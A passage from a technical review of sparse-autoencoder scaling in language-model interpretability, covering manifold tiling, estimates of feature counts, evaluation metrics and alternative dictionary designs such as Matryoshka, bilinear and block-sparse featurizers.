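Splitting also depends on the sparsity penalty. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes an experiment on small networks with 64 hidden units, trained on a task with a limited number of meaningful features. The SAEs' widths ranged from half to 16 times the number of hidden units. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 or more, the feature count levelled off as width increased, although a penalty of 10 suppressed features altogether. With a penalty of 0.01, the count kept growing across all the widths tested. Two researchers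 who widen SAEs on the same network could therefore reach opposite conclusions about splitting if they chose different penalties.

The closest test on a real manifold is again the one for line position. Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoders of three sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in each, and in all three the ranges gradually widen toward the end of the line. They call this division of the manifold "canonical" and suggest that the start of the line anchors it. They conclude that the ever finer tiling Michaud and colleagues feared does not occur in this setting.

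Gurnee and colleagues did find some splitting in another direction. Three latents responded between about 20 and 45 characters, but one was active for every line width, another responded more strongly on long lines, and the third responded more strongly close to the line's limit. If the manifold includes line width as well as position, these latents divide it more finely even though their ranges along the line are similar. They don't report how many latents of this kind each crosscoder had, so the total number on the manifold could have grown.

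Line position is also easy for an SAE to finish tiling because it is a one-dimensional curve. Suppose it matters on 1% of tokens, its loss falls at the ideal rate for a circle (β = 2), and a crosscoder with 10 million latents can find features as rare as one in 10 million tokens. Under the allocation model, line position would then get about 60 latents, or about 130 in a crosscoder ten times as wide. A hollow sphere in six dimensions, with β = 0.4 and the same frequency, would get about 1,900 latents, or about 10,000 in the wider crosscoder. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for line position, which fits an early plateau better than continued tiling. But a plateau on this curve doesn't imply one on manifolds with more dimensions, and there is no comparable test for those.

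## Can the number of features be extrapolated from SAE scaling?

SAE scaling results don't give a reliable estimate of the number of features in a network. To get one, we would have to convert the number of latents into a number of features, and the ratio between them depends on how much of the dictionary is used to tile manifolds.

### Three different counts

The phrase "number of features" can refer to three quantities:

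- **Latents in use:** the latents that still activate after training. These are easy to count.
- **Distinct features found, D(N):** the features with at least one latent. To count these, researchers need to know which latents represent the same feature.
- **Features the network has:** everything the network represents, whether or not an SAE has a latent for it.

The number of latents in an SAE is easily confused with the number of features in the model. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah writes that an SAE "resolved 13 million features". This appears to be a count of latents, since the widest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live latents.

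How many features the network has also depends on what counts as one feature. In the same collection, Olah describes a feature manifold as something like an infinite collection of one-dimensional features, one for each direction from the origin through the manifold. None of these directions is special, so counting them separately would make a single circle count as infinitely many features. Peng and colleagues show that a few one-dimensional features can produce a manifold if their activations are correlated, and they find small sets of latents that reproduce manifolds for dates and colours. On their account, a colour manifold would count as several features.

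### Counting live latents

The simplest estimate counts each live latent as one feature. This overestimates D(N) when several latents tile one feature, as the ten latents for line position do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also isn't a safe lower bound on the number of features in the network, because an SAE can keep adding tiles after it has found every feature.

Retraining the SAE from a different random starting point gives a partial check, because latents that correspond to real features should reappear. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, after one billion training tokens, about 64% of latents were stable across starting points at k = 64, about 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. Tiling could cause some of this instability, since a new starting point might shift all the tiles along a manifold. But k is a setting of the SAE, so changing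 it can't remove features from the network.

This also rules out estimating the number of features from the overlap between two SAEs, as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many animals appear in two separate samples. If two SAEs of the same width were random samples of the network's features, a 64% overlap would imply about 1.6 times as many features as one SAE has latents. The near-zero overlap at k = 256 would imply a far larger number for the same network. SAEs also don't sample features at random, because they favor common ones.

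The number of matches also depends on how similar two latents must be to count as the same feature. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on two embedding models. They found 11,000 matching features when they required a correlation of 0.7 between activations, and 27,000 when they required 0.5.

Even for one-dimensional features, their theory doesn't give a fixed ratio of features to latents. With α = 0.5, it guarantees that the number of recovered features grows at least as the cube root of the width, so making the SAE a thousand times wider guarantees only a tenfold increase. SAEs recovered a much larger share in their simulations, and they don't think the bound is tight.

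### Extending the loss curve

Another approach is to extrapolate the loss curve to the width at which the reducible loss reaches zero. If every feature were discrete, the reducible loss would come entirely from features without a latent, so this width would equal the number of features.

A power law never reaches zero, so the estimated number of features depends on the loss at which the extrapolation stops. For GPT-4 at k = 50, the reducible loss is about 1.68 × N^−0.181, which would fall to 0.01 at roughly two trillion latents. Reaching 0.001 would take more than 300,000 times as many.

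Training two trillion latents would also require far more data. Gao and colleagues trained their SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. With 50 active latents per token, that much data would produce two trillion activations, an average of only one for each of the two trillion latents. They found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew only as about N^0.65 for GPT-4, but they note that this trend must eventually break, because each latent would otherwise receive almost no training signal.

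Even if someone could train this SAE, the curve wouldn't reveal how many features it had found, because the exponent of 0.181 fits both regimes of the allocation model. If α = 0.181 and β is larger, a thousandfold widening finds 1,000 times as many features. If β = 0.181 and α is larger, the increase depends on α:

| α | D(N) grows as | Increase in features over a thousandfold widening |
|---|---|---|
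| 0.3 | N^0.908 | about 530 times |
| 0.5 | N^0.787 | about 230 times |
| 1 | N^0.591 | about 59 times |
| 2 | N^0.394 | about 15 times |

The absolute numbers differ even more. At two trillion latents, the model gives about 800 billion features if α = 0.181 and β = 1, but only about 1.5 billion if β = 0.181 and α = 0.5. The model's absolute counts are unreliable, so neither number is a forecast.

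Another problem with using the GPT-4 exponent in this way is that Gao and colleagues measured squared error at a fixed k, whereas the allocation model of Michaud and colleagues uses squared error plus a sparsity penalty. Tiling can affect these two losses differently, so a β for one need not apply to the other. On a circle, for example, tiles beyond the third lower only the L1 penalty of an ideal reconstruction, but in a TopK SAE with k = 1 they lower the squared error itself.

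The extrapolated width also changes with k. At the same cutoff of 0.01, the GPT-4 law gives about 24 trillion latents at k = 32 and 36 billion at k = 128. If these were estimates of the number of features in GPT-4, they would have to agree.

### Extrapolating from concept frequencies

Templeton and colleagues' concept test on Claude 3 Sonnet provides another basis for extrapolation. If its frequency cutoff keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of live latents, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens will take about a billion live latents. Tiling doesn't undermine this estimate by itself, because the measured trend already includes the effect of any latents used for tiling.

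Estimating the number of features from the trend is harder, because it requires knowing how many features lie above each frequency. If frequencies follow the power law, lowering the cutoff by a factor of 100 multiplies the number of features by 100^(1/(1+α)), which is about 80 for α = 0.05, 22 for α = 0.5 and 10 for α = 1. The concept test doesn't determine which α is right.

In "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah estimates the number of features from what Claude can recall instead of from the frequency curve. The 13 million latents included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude can also recall small coffee shops in the city and answer questions about street intersections. Olah assumes there are at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. He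 adds that Claude can identify him, although the SAE was far from having a latent for him, and that features for memorized text could be numerous and extremely rare.

The argument is persuasive evidence that SAEs miss many things the model knows, but not that each of those things has its own feature. A network could represent a coffee shop by combining features for its neighbourhood, its type of business and its name. The argument also applies a ratio from San Francisco geography to everything else Claude knows. Olah presents it as a possibility, in a collection meant to be read like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

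If Olah is right, tiling increases the number of latents needed to find the missing features. Finding a hundred times as many features takes about a hundred times as many latents in the discovery regime, but about 350 times as many in the tiling regime with β = 0.181 and α = 0.5.

These rare features may account for little of the reconstruction error, however many there are. If an SAE had found exactly the 13 million most common features, the rest would make up about 0.02% of all feature occurrences for α = 0.5, and about 5% for α = 0.181. SAEs commonly leave 20–30% of the variance unexplained, so most of it probably comes from something other than missing rare features.

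### How much of the remainder could more width recover?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) use "dark matter" to mean this unexplained variance rather than rare features. They tried to predict the error of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the original activation vector, using a linear map for each SAE.

The reasoning is that a feature without a latent leaves its whole contribution in the error. If its direction is nearly orthogonal to the others, a linear map can recover that contribution. Mistakes on features the SAE represents should be harder to predict linearly, because they come from a nonlinear encoder. The linear map predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

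For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents per token, Engels and colleagues fitted the total unexplained fraction as 0.186 + 2.708 × N^−0.317. The part that the linear map could not predict stayed at about 0.122 at every width. The fits divide the error as follows, in percentage points of total variance:

| Width | Total unexplained | Falls with width | Linear, does not fall | Nonlinear |
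|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 131,072 | 25.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 12.2 |

Engels and colleagues attribute the part of the error that falls with width to missing features. On this fit, making the SAE with about a million latents infinitely wide would remove only 15% of its remaining error. Under the GPT-4 law, more width could still remove only about 30% of the error left at 16 million latents and k = 50. Both figures assume that the fitted floor is constant.

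Several checks suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE error differ in kind. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret. Choosing the active latents with a slower search procedure cut total error by 3–5% but barely changed the nonlinear part, so a better encoder alone may not help much.

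The interpretation is less certain than the measurement. Engels and colleagues tested it on artificial activations built from an SAE's own latents, and their estimates closely tracked the noise they had added. The test failed when they used random directions in place of the latents. The nonlinear part also fell somewhat with width at some other layers, although there were too few SAEs to be sure.

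Tiling creates another difficulty because it can be mistaken for absent features. Suppose latents tile a manifold evenly in all directions and leave a fraction s of its variance unexplained. If the reconstruction is the best available from the active latents, the best linear prediction of the error is s times the original point. The linear part of the error is then a fraction s² of the manifold's variance, and the nonlinear part is s(1 − s).

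If finer tiling reduces s from 60% to 40%, the linear part falls from 36% to 16% of the manifold's variance, while the nonlinear part stays at 24%. Engels and colleagues attribute this pattern to newly found features. But if s falls from 10% to 5%, most of the improvement is in the nonlinear part. Their flat nonlinear error is therefore evidence against large gains from finer tiling on manifolds that the SAE already reconstructs well, but it doesn't rule out coarse tiling of manifolds with many dimensions. This derivation assumes that the manifold's subspace is orthogonal to those of other features.

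Later work suggests that some of the linear remainder can be recovered without more width. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 9B on clinical text only. Their errors were smaller than those of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share of the error was nonlinear. So the general SAEs were missing linear structure that an SAE trained on one subject could represent. This doesn't show that a single general SAE could do the same for every subject at once.

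The size of the remainder also depends on which variance researchers count. In some networks, one direction with extremely large values dominates the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, almost all of it along that direction, but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. With 64 active latents, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33% across the tested models.

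### How many features could fit?

Mathematical limits on superposition offer a way to reason about totals without an SAE, but they concern a different question. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many neurons a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. The answer depends on how the network reads them:

- If any method of reading is allowed, a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is enough.
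- If a linear function must read each feature, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and the requirement can't be much lower.

In both cases, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The limits are also extremely sensitive to k. The constant in the linear formula is unknown, but if it were 1, a layer with 4,096 neurons could hold about 28,000 features at k = 20 and about 6 × 10^17 at k = 10.

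The linear limit is strict because it requires every feature to be readable for every possible combination of k active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that the number of neurons only needs to be proportional to k log m if reading only has to succeed with high probability on a given input. This weaker requirement allows far more features and is probably closer to what a network needs in practice.

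These results show how many features a layer could hold, but we can't infer from them how many it actually holds. They make Olah's billion features plausible, but they would also make a million or a trillion plausible.

### Counts that tiling distorts less

Counting groups of latents is a more promising approach. Researchers would use co-activation to identify latents that tile the same manifold, then count each group as one feature. If the grouping were accurate, the number of groups would estimate D(N) directly. This approach also wouldn't need a thousandfold widening to show a difference. In the GPT-4 example, a tenfold widening should produce ten times as many groups if α = 0.181, but only about six times as many if β = 0.181 and α = 0.5.

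The main risk is putting distinct features in the same group. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features in one SAE with 131,072 latents, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. These latents fire together because their concepts are nested, even though they don't tile a manifold. Grouping by decoder direction has a similar problem. Among latents for words starting with "a" and related prefixes, the median similarity fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the one with 131,072. Grouping by similarity could therefore merge features in the narrower SAE and separate them in the wider one, making it look as if the wider SAE had discovered new features.

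Researchers can avoid grouping by checking for a fixed list of known concepts at each width, so extra latents for the same concept don't raise the count. Gao and colleagues did this with 61 classification tasks, looking for the single latent that best predicted each answer. Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies: word prefixes, cities and biological species. For each entry, they chose the best latent and activation threshold on one set of examples and tested them on another. Across SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, average recovery at every level of the hierarchies was highest in one of the two widest SAEs.

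A concept can still disappear from the list for reasons unrelated to width. In the SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" fired on 96% of "ab" words. That share fell to 24% at 2,048 latents, where another latent covered most "ab" words, and returned to 95% at 131,072. Peng and colleagues had used a larger k for the wider SAEs, and the dip went away when they raised k in the narrower ones to match. A comparison of widths therefore has to rule out changes in sparsity as the cause of a disappearance.

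Checking one latent per concept also understates how well an SAE recovers manifolds, because each latent responds to only part of a manifold. Lists of known concepts therefore work best for discrete concepts, and manifolds are better tested separately, using groups of latents. These lists can be used to measure how recovery changes with SAE width, but they can't give the total number of features unless the listed concepts are representative of the network's features, and concepts that people can name in advance probably aren't.

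## Does a lower loss mean a better dictionary?

A lower loss doesn't by itself mean a better dictionary. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token reconstructs everything but identifies no features. Gao and colleagues use this limiting case to explain why better reconstruction at a given sparsity isn't always an improvement.

No real SAE comes near this limit for a whole activation space. If activations pointed evenly in all directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, reducing the error to 10% with one active latent would take more than 10^380 latents. The same accuracy takes far fewer latents on a single manifold, about six for a circle and on the order of a thousand for a hollow sphere in six dimensions. Tiling can therefore approach the limit on a single manifold, even if the rest of the dictionary works as intended.

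### Reconstruction and substituted-model loss

Explained variance is one minus the normalised reconstruction error, so it rises whenever finer tiles lower the error. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare the errors of dictionaries with different widths, because a wider dictionary lets more information through. For example, with 50 active, identifying which latents fired takes about 350 more bits per token at 16 million latents than at 131,072. An SAE can use those bits to locate a point more precisely on a manifold it already represents.

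Substituted-model loss measures how well an SAE's reconstruction preserves the information the language model uses to make predictions. Researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Gao and colleagues found that this increase in loss followed a clean power law in reconstruction error when they varied only the SAE's width.

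*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. Increasing the dictionary size from 768 to 98,304 latents reduced the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14 and raised the share of the model's loss recovered from 91.5% to 98.0%. Finer tiling could contribute to both improvements. If a model uses a continuous variable, such as the position in a line of text, reconstructing that variable more accurately should improve the model's predictions, even if a smaller SAE had already found the feature.

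The percentage of loss recovered can also make an SAE look better than it is, because the baseline is a model with the activation set to zero, which predicts very badly. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when the SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

### Single-latent probes

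Another test is whether the SAE has a latent for a concept chosen in advance. Gao and colleagues found that wider SAEs for GPT-2 small generally did better on their 61 single-latent tasks, although they call the metric "quite noisy".

Later results are less clear. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. Scores on its 35 probing tasks barely differed between widths. Leask and colleagues found that the effect of width on single-latent accuracy depended on the dataset.

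None of these studies scored a known tiled manifold, but we can work out what to expect. Suppose 20 latents divide a range of temperatures evenly without overlapping, and the task is to distinguish the warmer half from the colder half. The best single latent fires on only a tenth of the warm examples, so its accuracy is 55%. If four latents divided the range instead, the best one would reach 75%. Finer tiling lowers the score on this task, but it would raise the score on the task of identifying one narrow band of temperatures.

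This calculation applies to SAEBench, which uses each latent's value after the activation function has set low values to zero. Gao and colleagues used the value before that step. On a circle, this earlier value rises and falls smoothly all the way around, so a classifier with its own threshold could separate the two halves perfectly, however narrow the tile. The two versions of the metric could therefore give the same dictionary different scores.

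### Explanation scores

Automated explanation scores measure how well a short description predicts when a latent activates. In SAEBench, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description. A language model then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the latent, where ten are random and four come from text that activates it. The scores generally rose with width in every design.

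Gao and colleagues used a method that needs less compute and describes a latent with short token patterns that can include wildcards. Latents were easiest to describe in wide SAEs with few active latents.

Tiles should score well because a narrow latent often has a simple, accurate description, such as "temperatures in the sixties". Even the vaguer "temperatures" could do well in SAEBench, since few of the ten random passages would mention a temperature. In a similar example from Gao and colleagues, a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an older scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". They note that this problem, where overly broad explanations can score well, gets worse as wider SAEs learn more specific latents.

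The scores also apply to latents one at a time. A manifold with 100 tiles could produce 100 good scores even if no description identified the continuous variable that the tiles share.

### Removing latents

If a latent corresponds to something the network uses, removing it might affect only a few of the network's predictions. Gao and colleagues tested this by setting one latent to zero and recording the changes to the scores of all possible tokens at 16 positions. If v is the list of changes and M is its length, their measure of concentration is:

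(‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂)² / M

The result is close to 0 when the effect falls on a few tokens and 1 when it is spread equally across all of them. SAE latents in GPT-2 small scored 10–14%, compared with about 60% for single entries of the activation vector. Wider SAEs generally had more concentrated effects.

A tile could also score well on this measure, because removing a latent for the 1990s, for example, should mainly change predictions that depend on the decade. The formula also ignores the size of the effect, so the score would stay the same if an SAE split that latent into two with weaker but otherwise identical effects.

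SAEBench includes a harder test called spurious correlation removal. It starts with a classifier that has learned to predict a person's profession partly from gender. Researchers set the latents most closely related to gender, usually 20, to zero and check whether the classifier improves. It improves only if those latents contain most of the information about gender.

In most SAE designs, wider dictionaries performed worse, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting or absorption is the cause. Manifold tiling should produce the same decline, because removing 20 of 100 equally important tiles leaves 80% of the variable in place. Training could also be a cause, because every SAE saw the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones had less data per latent.

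Feature absorption also got worse with width in every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. To measure it, SAEBench finds the direction in activation space that best identifies a word's first letter, then finds the main latents for that letter. The absorption score is the share of the direction that comes from other latents. A letter can have up to ten main latents, but each one after the first must raise a classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

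First letters are discrete, so these results don't measure tiling. If researchers applied the same rules to the warm half of a temperature manifold, split into 20 equal, non-overlapping tiles, the score would be about 50%, because ten tiles would count as main latents and the other ten as absorbing them. With 100 tiles, adding a second latent would raise F1 by only about 0.02, so only one would count as a main latent and the score would be about 99%. Finer tiling would therefore look worse on this metric but better on explanation scores.

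### Why a wider SAE need not contain a narrower one

If width only added features, a wide SAE would contain everything in a narrow one plus some new latents. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between SAEs of different widths, which they call stitching. They called a latent in the wider SAE "novel" if its decoder direction had a similarity below 0.7 to that of every latent in the narrower one. They called the others "reconstruction latents" because these mostly represent information the narrower SAE already has.

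Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were novel compared with a narrower SAE of 768 latents. Adding them to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so it had been missing information. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the narrower SAE. The wider SAE's other 879 latents were reconstruction latents, which is more latents than the narrower SAE has in total. The wider SAE therefore added information and also divided up existing information in a new way.

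Chance differences between training runs don't seem to explain the result. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a close match.

Some latents in the wider SAEs each resembled several latents in the narrower one. Leask and colleagues explain this with a toy example of three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. A wider SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, and activate only one. This is sparser, but "blue" and "square" no longer have their own latents.

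To look for such combinations in a real SAE, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, Germany and famous people, among others. Given descriptions of such parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these parts don't fully account for what the latents contain.

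The parts resembled the latents of an SAE with 3,072 latents trained directly on GPT-2. Leask and colleagues conclude that wider SAEs partly combine the units of narrower ones, and that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

Tiling can make a new latent seem to add information even when the narrow SAE already has latents for the same feature. Suppose the feature is a sphere in six-dimensional space, and the narrow SAE has 12 latents, one in each direction along each axis. A new tile equally far from all six axes would have a similarity of only 0.41 to the nearest existing latent, so it would count as novel. If the narrow SAE reconstructed that region poorly, adding the tile would also reduce the error.

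### What tiles are good for

A latent that fires between 35 and 55 characters into a line gives accurate information about the network, and so does one for the 1990s. These tiles aren't mistakes in the way that a latent firing on unrelated inputs is. For finding text about a particular decade, a narrow latent is more useful than a direction for years in general.

A group of latents can also preserve the manifold's shape. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the line-position curve from the ten latents that tile it, and Bhalla and colleagues recovered several manifolds by finding latents with related patterns of activity.

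Tiles are less convenient when the task involves the whole variable. Moving a representation smoothly from one year to another requires lowering some latents while raising others, and removing the concept of a year requires finding every latent that tiles it. Michaud and colleagues also warn that tiles take up width that could have gone to rarer features.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs keep ordinary latents but change the incentive to split them. They contain a series of nested dictionaries, each made up of the first m latents, and training adds together their reconstruction errors:

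loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the input well without the later latents, which encourages its latents to stay broad. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the nested version's parent latent kept firing in the toy hierarchy where a standard SAE's parent latent stopped.

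The smallest dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE should learn a coarse representation of a manifold, because it has too few latents for fine tiles. Later latents can still reduce the loss by tiling, so nesting should preserve a coarse description while allowing finer ones. Bhalla and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs in their Llama tests but averaged the results across SAE designs, so it isn't clear whether nesting helped.

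The evidence on discrete concepts is stronger. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B scored best on five of the eight metrics at typical sparsity levels, although they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than TopK SAEs. They were also the only design whose score for removing spurious correlations generally improved with width. That advantage did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts less clearly.

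In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found nearly the opposite trade-off. Their Matryoshka SAEs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary TopK SAEs, but ordinary SAEs cut down to their most important latents were easier to interpret. They used an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B than SAEBench did, and a tenth as much training data, so the results aren't directly comparable.

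Nesting also doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Latents with more than one dimension

Bilinear autoencoders change what a latent can detect. An ordinary latent depends on the activation's projection onto one direction. A bilinear latent can add up several squared projections:

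z = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

With two perpendicular directions and equal weights, z is the same at every point on a circle around the origin in their plane, so one latent can stay active around the whole circle. Researchers find a point's position on the circle by projecting the activation onto v₁ and v₂.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) used an early version of the bilinear autoencoder to find structures such as an off-centre circle for the first digits of years. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 language model. The first limited each latent to one direction, the second let it combine a few, and the third had no limit.

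Combining a few directions consistently gave a lower error than using one, and removing the limit reduced it further. But the unlimited version was also the hardest to interpret, because most of its latents spread over many dimensions, whereas five dimensions captured most of the latents in the restricted version.

Dooms and colleagues also compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% when sparsity was similar. This supports the idea that a group's structure can be more stable than its individual latents. They did not test how removing these latents affects the model, or count how many latents share a manifold at different widths.

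### Blocks of latents

Block-sparse featurizers go further and make a group of directions the basic unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary into blocks of b directions. In two of its three designs, only the k blocks with the largest overall activation stay active. Each active block can combine its directions freely, with positive or negative values.

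With blocks, tiling a manifold that fits inside one block should no longer lower the loss. A block with two directions can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, at any radius, so a second block would not improve the reconstruction. In the allocation model, the manifold's loss would fall in a single step, as it does for a discrete feature. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) also predicts less tiling. A manifold that spans more than b dimensions could still spread across several blocks.

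Fel and colleagues tested this on mixtures of synthetic manifolds. The best-matching block explained 93–97% of the variance in each manifold on average, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. The test scores only one unit per manifold, so the SAE's low score shows that it split each manifold across several units, but it may still have kept the information.

Fel and colleagues also returned to a well-known set of neurons in Inception-v1 that detect curves at different angles. Both the neurons and the latents of an earlier SAE tile the full range of angles. A single 16-dimensional block covered the whole range, and 89% of its variance came from three patterns that complete one, two and three cycles as the curve rotates. This is direct evidence that a single block can replace tiles on a real manifold, although it comes from only one manifold, which researchers already knew about.

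Other work tries to make this outcome more reliable. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* adds a penalty that lets each block shrink to the number of dimensions it needs. It proves that, under the conditions of its theory, the best solution recovers a feature's subspace in a single block. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) holds that blocks can capture a feature compactly but don't guarantee it, and uses objects in images to guide what each block learns.

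One block with as many directions as the activation vector has dimensions would reconstruct everything perfectly, but we would learn as little from it as from the infinitely wide SAE. Larger blocks also make it easier to combine unrelated features that often occur together. Fel and colleagues found that reconstruction improved whenever they increased the width, the number of active blocks or the block size, so they could not use it to choose the best dictionary.

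They instead used description length, the number of bits needed to record an activation to a chosen accuracy. This includes the bits for identifying the active blocks, their values and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits needed to store the dictionary. Blocks take fewer bits to identify than separate latents. Choosing 16 blocks of three directions from 10,000 takes about 170 bits, while choosing 48 separate latents from 30,000 takes about 510. Larger blocks leave less error but have more values to record, so beyond some size, enlarging them no longer reduces the description length.

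On the vision model DINOv3, block-sparse dictionaries needed fewer bits than SAEs at every width and sparsity level tested. Blocks with two to four dimensions did best. When Fel and colleagues allowed up to 16 dimensions, the average block used about three.

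## Can scaling exponents be compared across layers, models and SAE designs?

Published scaling exponents usually can't be compared directly. The exponent varies between the layers of a single model. Even for one layer, it depends on the widths tested, the training budget and whether the fitted curve includes a loss floor. On one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, changing only the training budget and whether the curve includes a loss floor moves the exponent from about 0.05 to 0.49.

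### Exponents for 68 layers

Zaher and colleagues ran the first study of SAE scaling across layers. They used 844 JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Most layers have SAEs of only two widths, about 16,000 and 65,000 latents in the 2B model and about 16,000 and 131,000 in the 9B model. Three layers in each model have more widths, up to seven.

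The SAEs also differ in sparsity, so Zaher and colleagues interpolated between SAEs of the same layer and width to estimate the loss at a given number of active latents. They then fitted this formula to each layer:

ln L = a + b ln k + c ln N + g ln k ln N

This is the GPT-4 scaling law without its floor term. The width exponent is e = −(c + g ln k), and the main results use k = 50. Because there are only two widths, e is in effect the slope of a line between two points on logarithmic axes. Calculating that slope directly gave the same answer to within 0.01 at nearly every layer.

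In both models, the exponent starts high, falls to a low in the middle layers, peaks about five-sixths of the way through and drops again near the end. A law fitted at one layer therefore doesn't describe the whole network.

### Measuring a layer's geometry

Zaher and colleagues suspected that the exponent depends on the shape of the activations. They measured this shape on 50,000 activation vectors per layer and measured the SAEs' errors on separate vectors.

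Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data vary locally. The estimate uses the ratio of each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. This ratio tends to be closer to 1 when the data have more dimensions.

To estimate curvature, they fitted a flat patch to each point's 30 nearest neighbours and measured the share of variance outside the patch, then did the same with 200 neighbours. This share stays the same on a flat surface as the neighbourhood grows but rises on a curved one, and the curvature score is the size of the rise. They also measured how much the patches tilt between neighbouring points and how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

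Layers with higher curvature scores had lower exponents. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in the exponent, or 87% when each layer was predicted from the others. Intrinsic dimension alone explained 81%, or 74% with layers held out. In the 2B model, curvature explained 98% both with and without layers held out.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because geometry and exponents both change smoothly with depth. A flexible curve based on layer position alone explains 99% of the variation in both models. Zaher and colleagues therefore held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers, along with the layers on either side. The best depth-only curve then explained only 18% of the variation in the 9B model, and in the 2B model every such curve did worse than guessing the average. Dimension and curvature together still explained 96% in the 9B model and 83% in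 the 2B model.

This is good evidence that geometry carries information about a layer beyond its position. But neighbouring layers have almost the same exponent, so 68 layers provide far fewer than 68 independent tests.

### How a floor lowers the measured slope

The exponents for most layers come from fits without a floor, so they may understate how fast the reducible loss falls. Let R(N) be the reducible loss, falling as N^−e, and let B be the floor. The slope of the total loss between widths N₁ and N₂ is then:

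slope = e − ln[(1 + B/R(N₂)) / (1 + B/R(N₁))] / ln(N₂/N₁)

The reducible loss is smaller at the larger width, so the floor is a larger share of the total loss there and the correction is always positive. The table gives the slope for a true exponent of 0.39.

| Floor as a share of the loss at 16,384 latents | Slope up to 65,536 | Slope up to 131,072 | Slope up to 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
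| One third | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Two thirds | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The same thing happens at the three layers of Gemma 2 2B where a floor was fitted. With the floor, the exponent is 0.38 to 0.40 at all three. Without it, the exponent falls from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rises. A floor of about a third of the loss at 16,384 latents would account for the 0.23, and a floor of nearly two thirds would account for the 0.12. The reducible loss therefore falls at almost the same rate in these layers, and they differ mainly in the size of the floor, at least over the widths tested.

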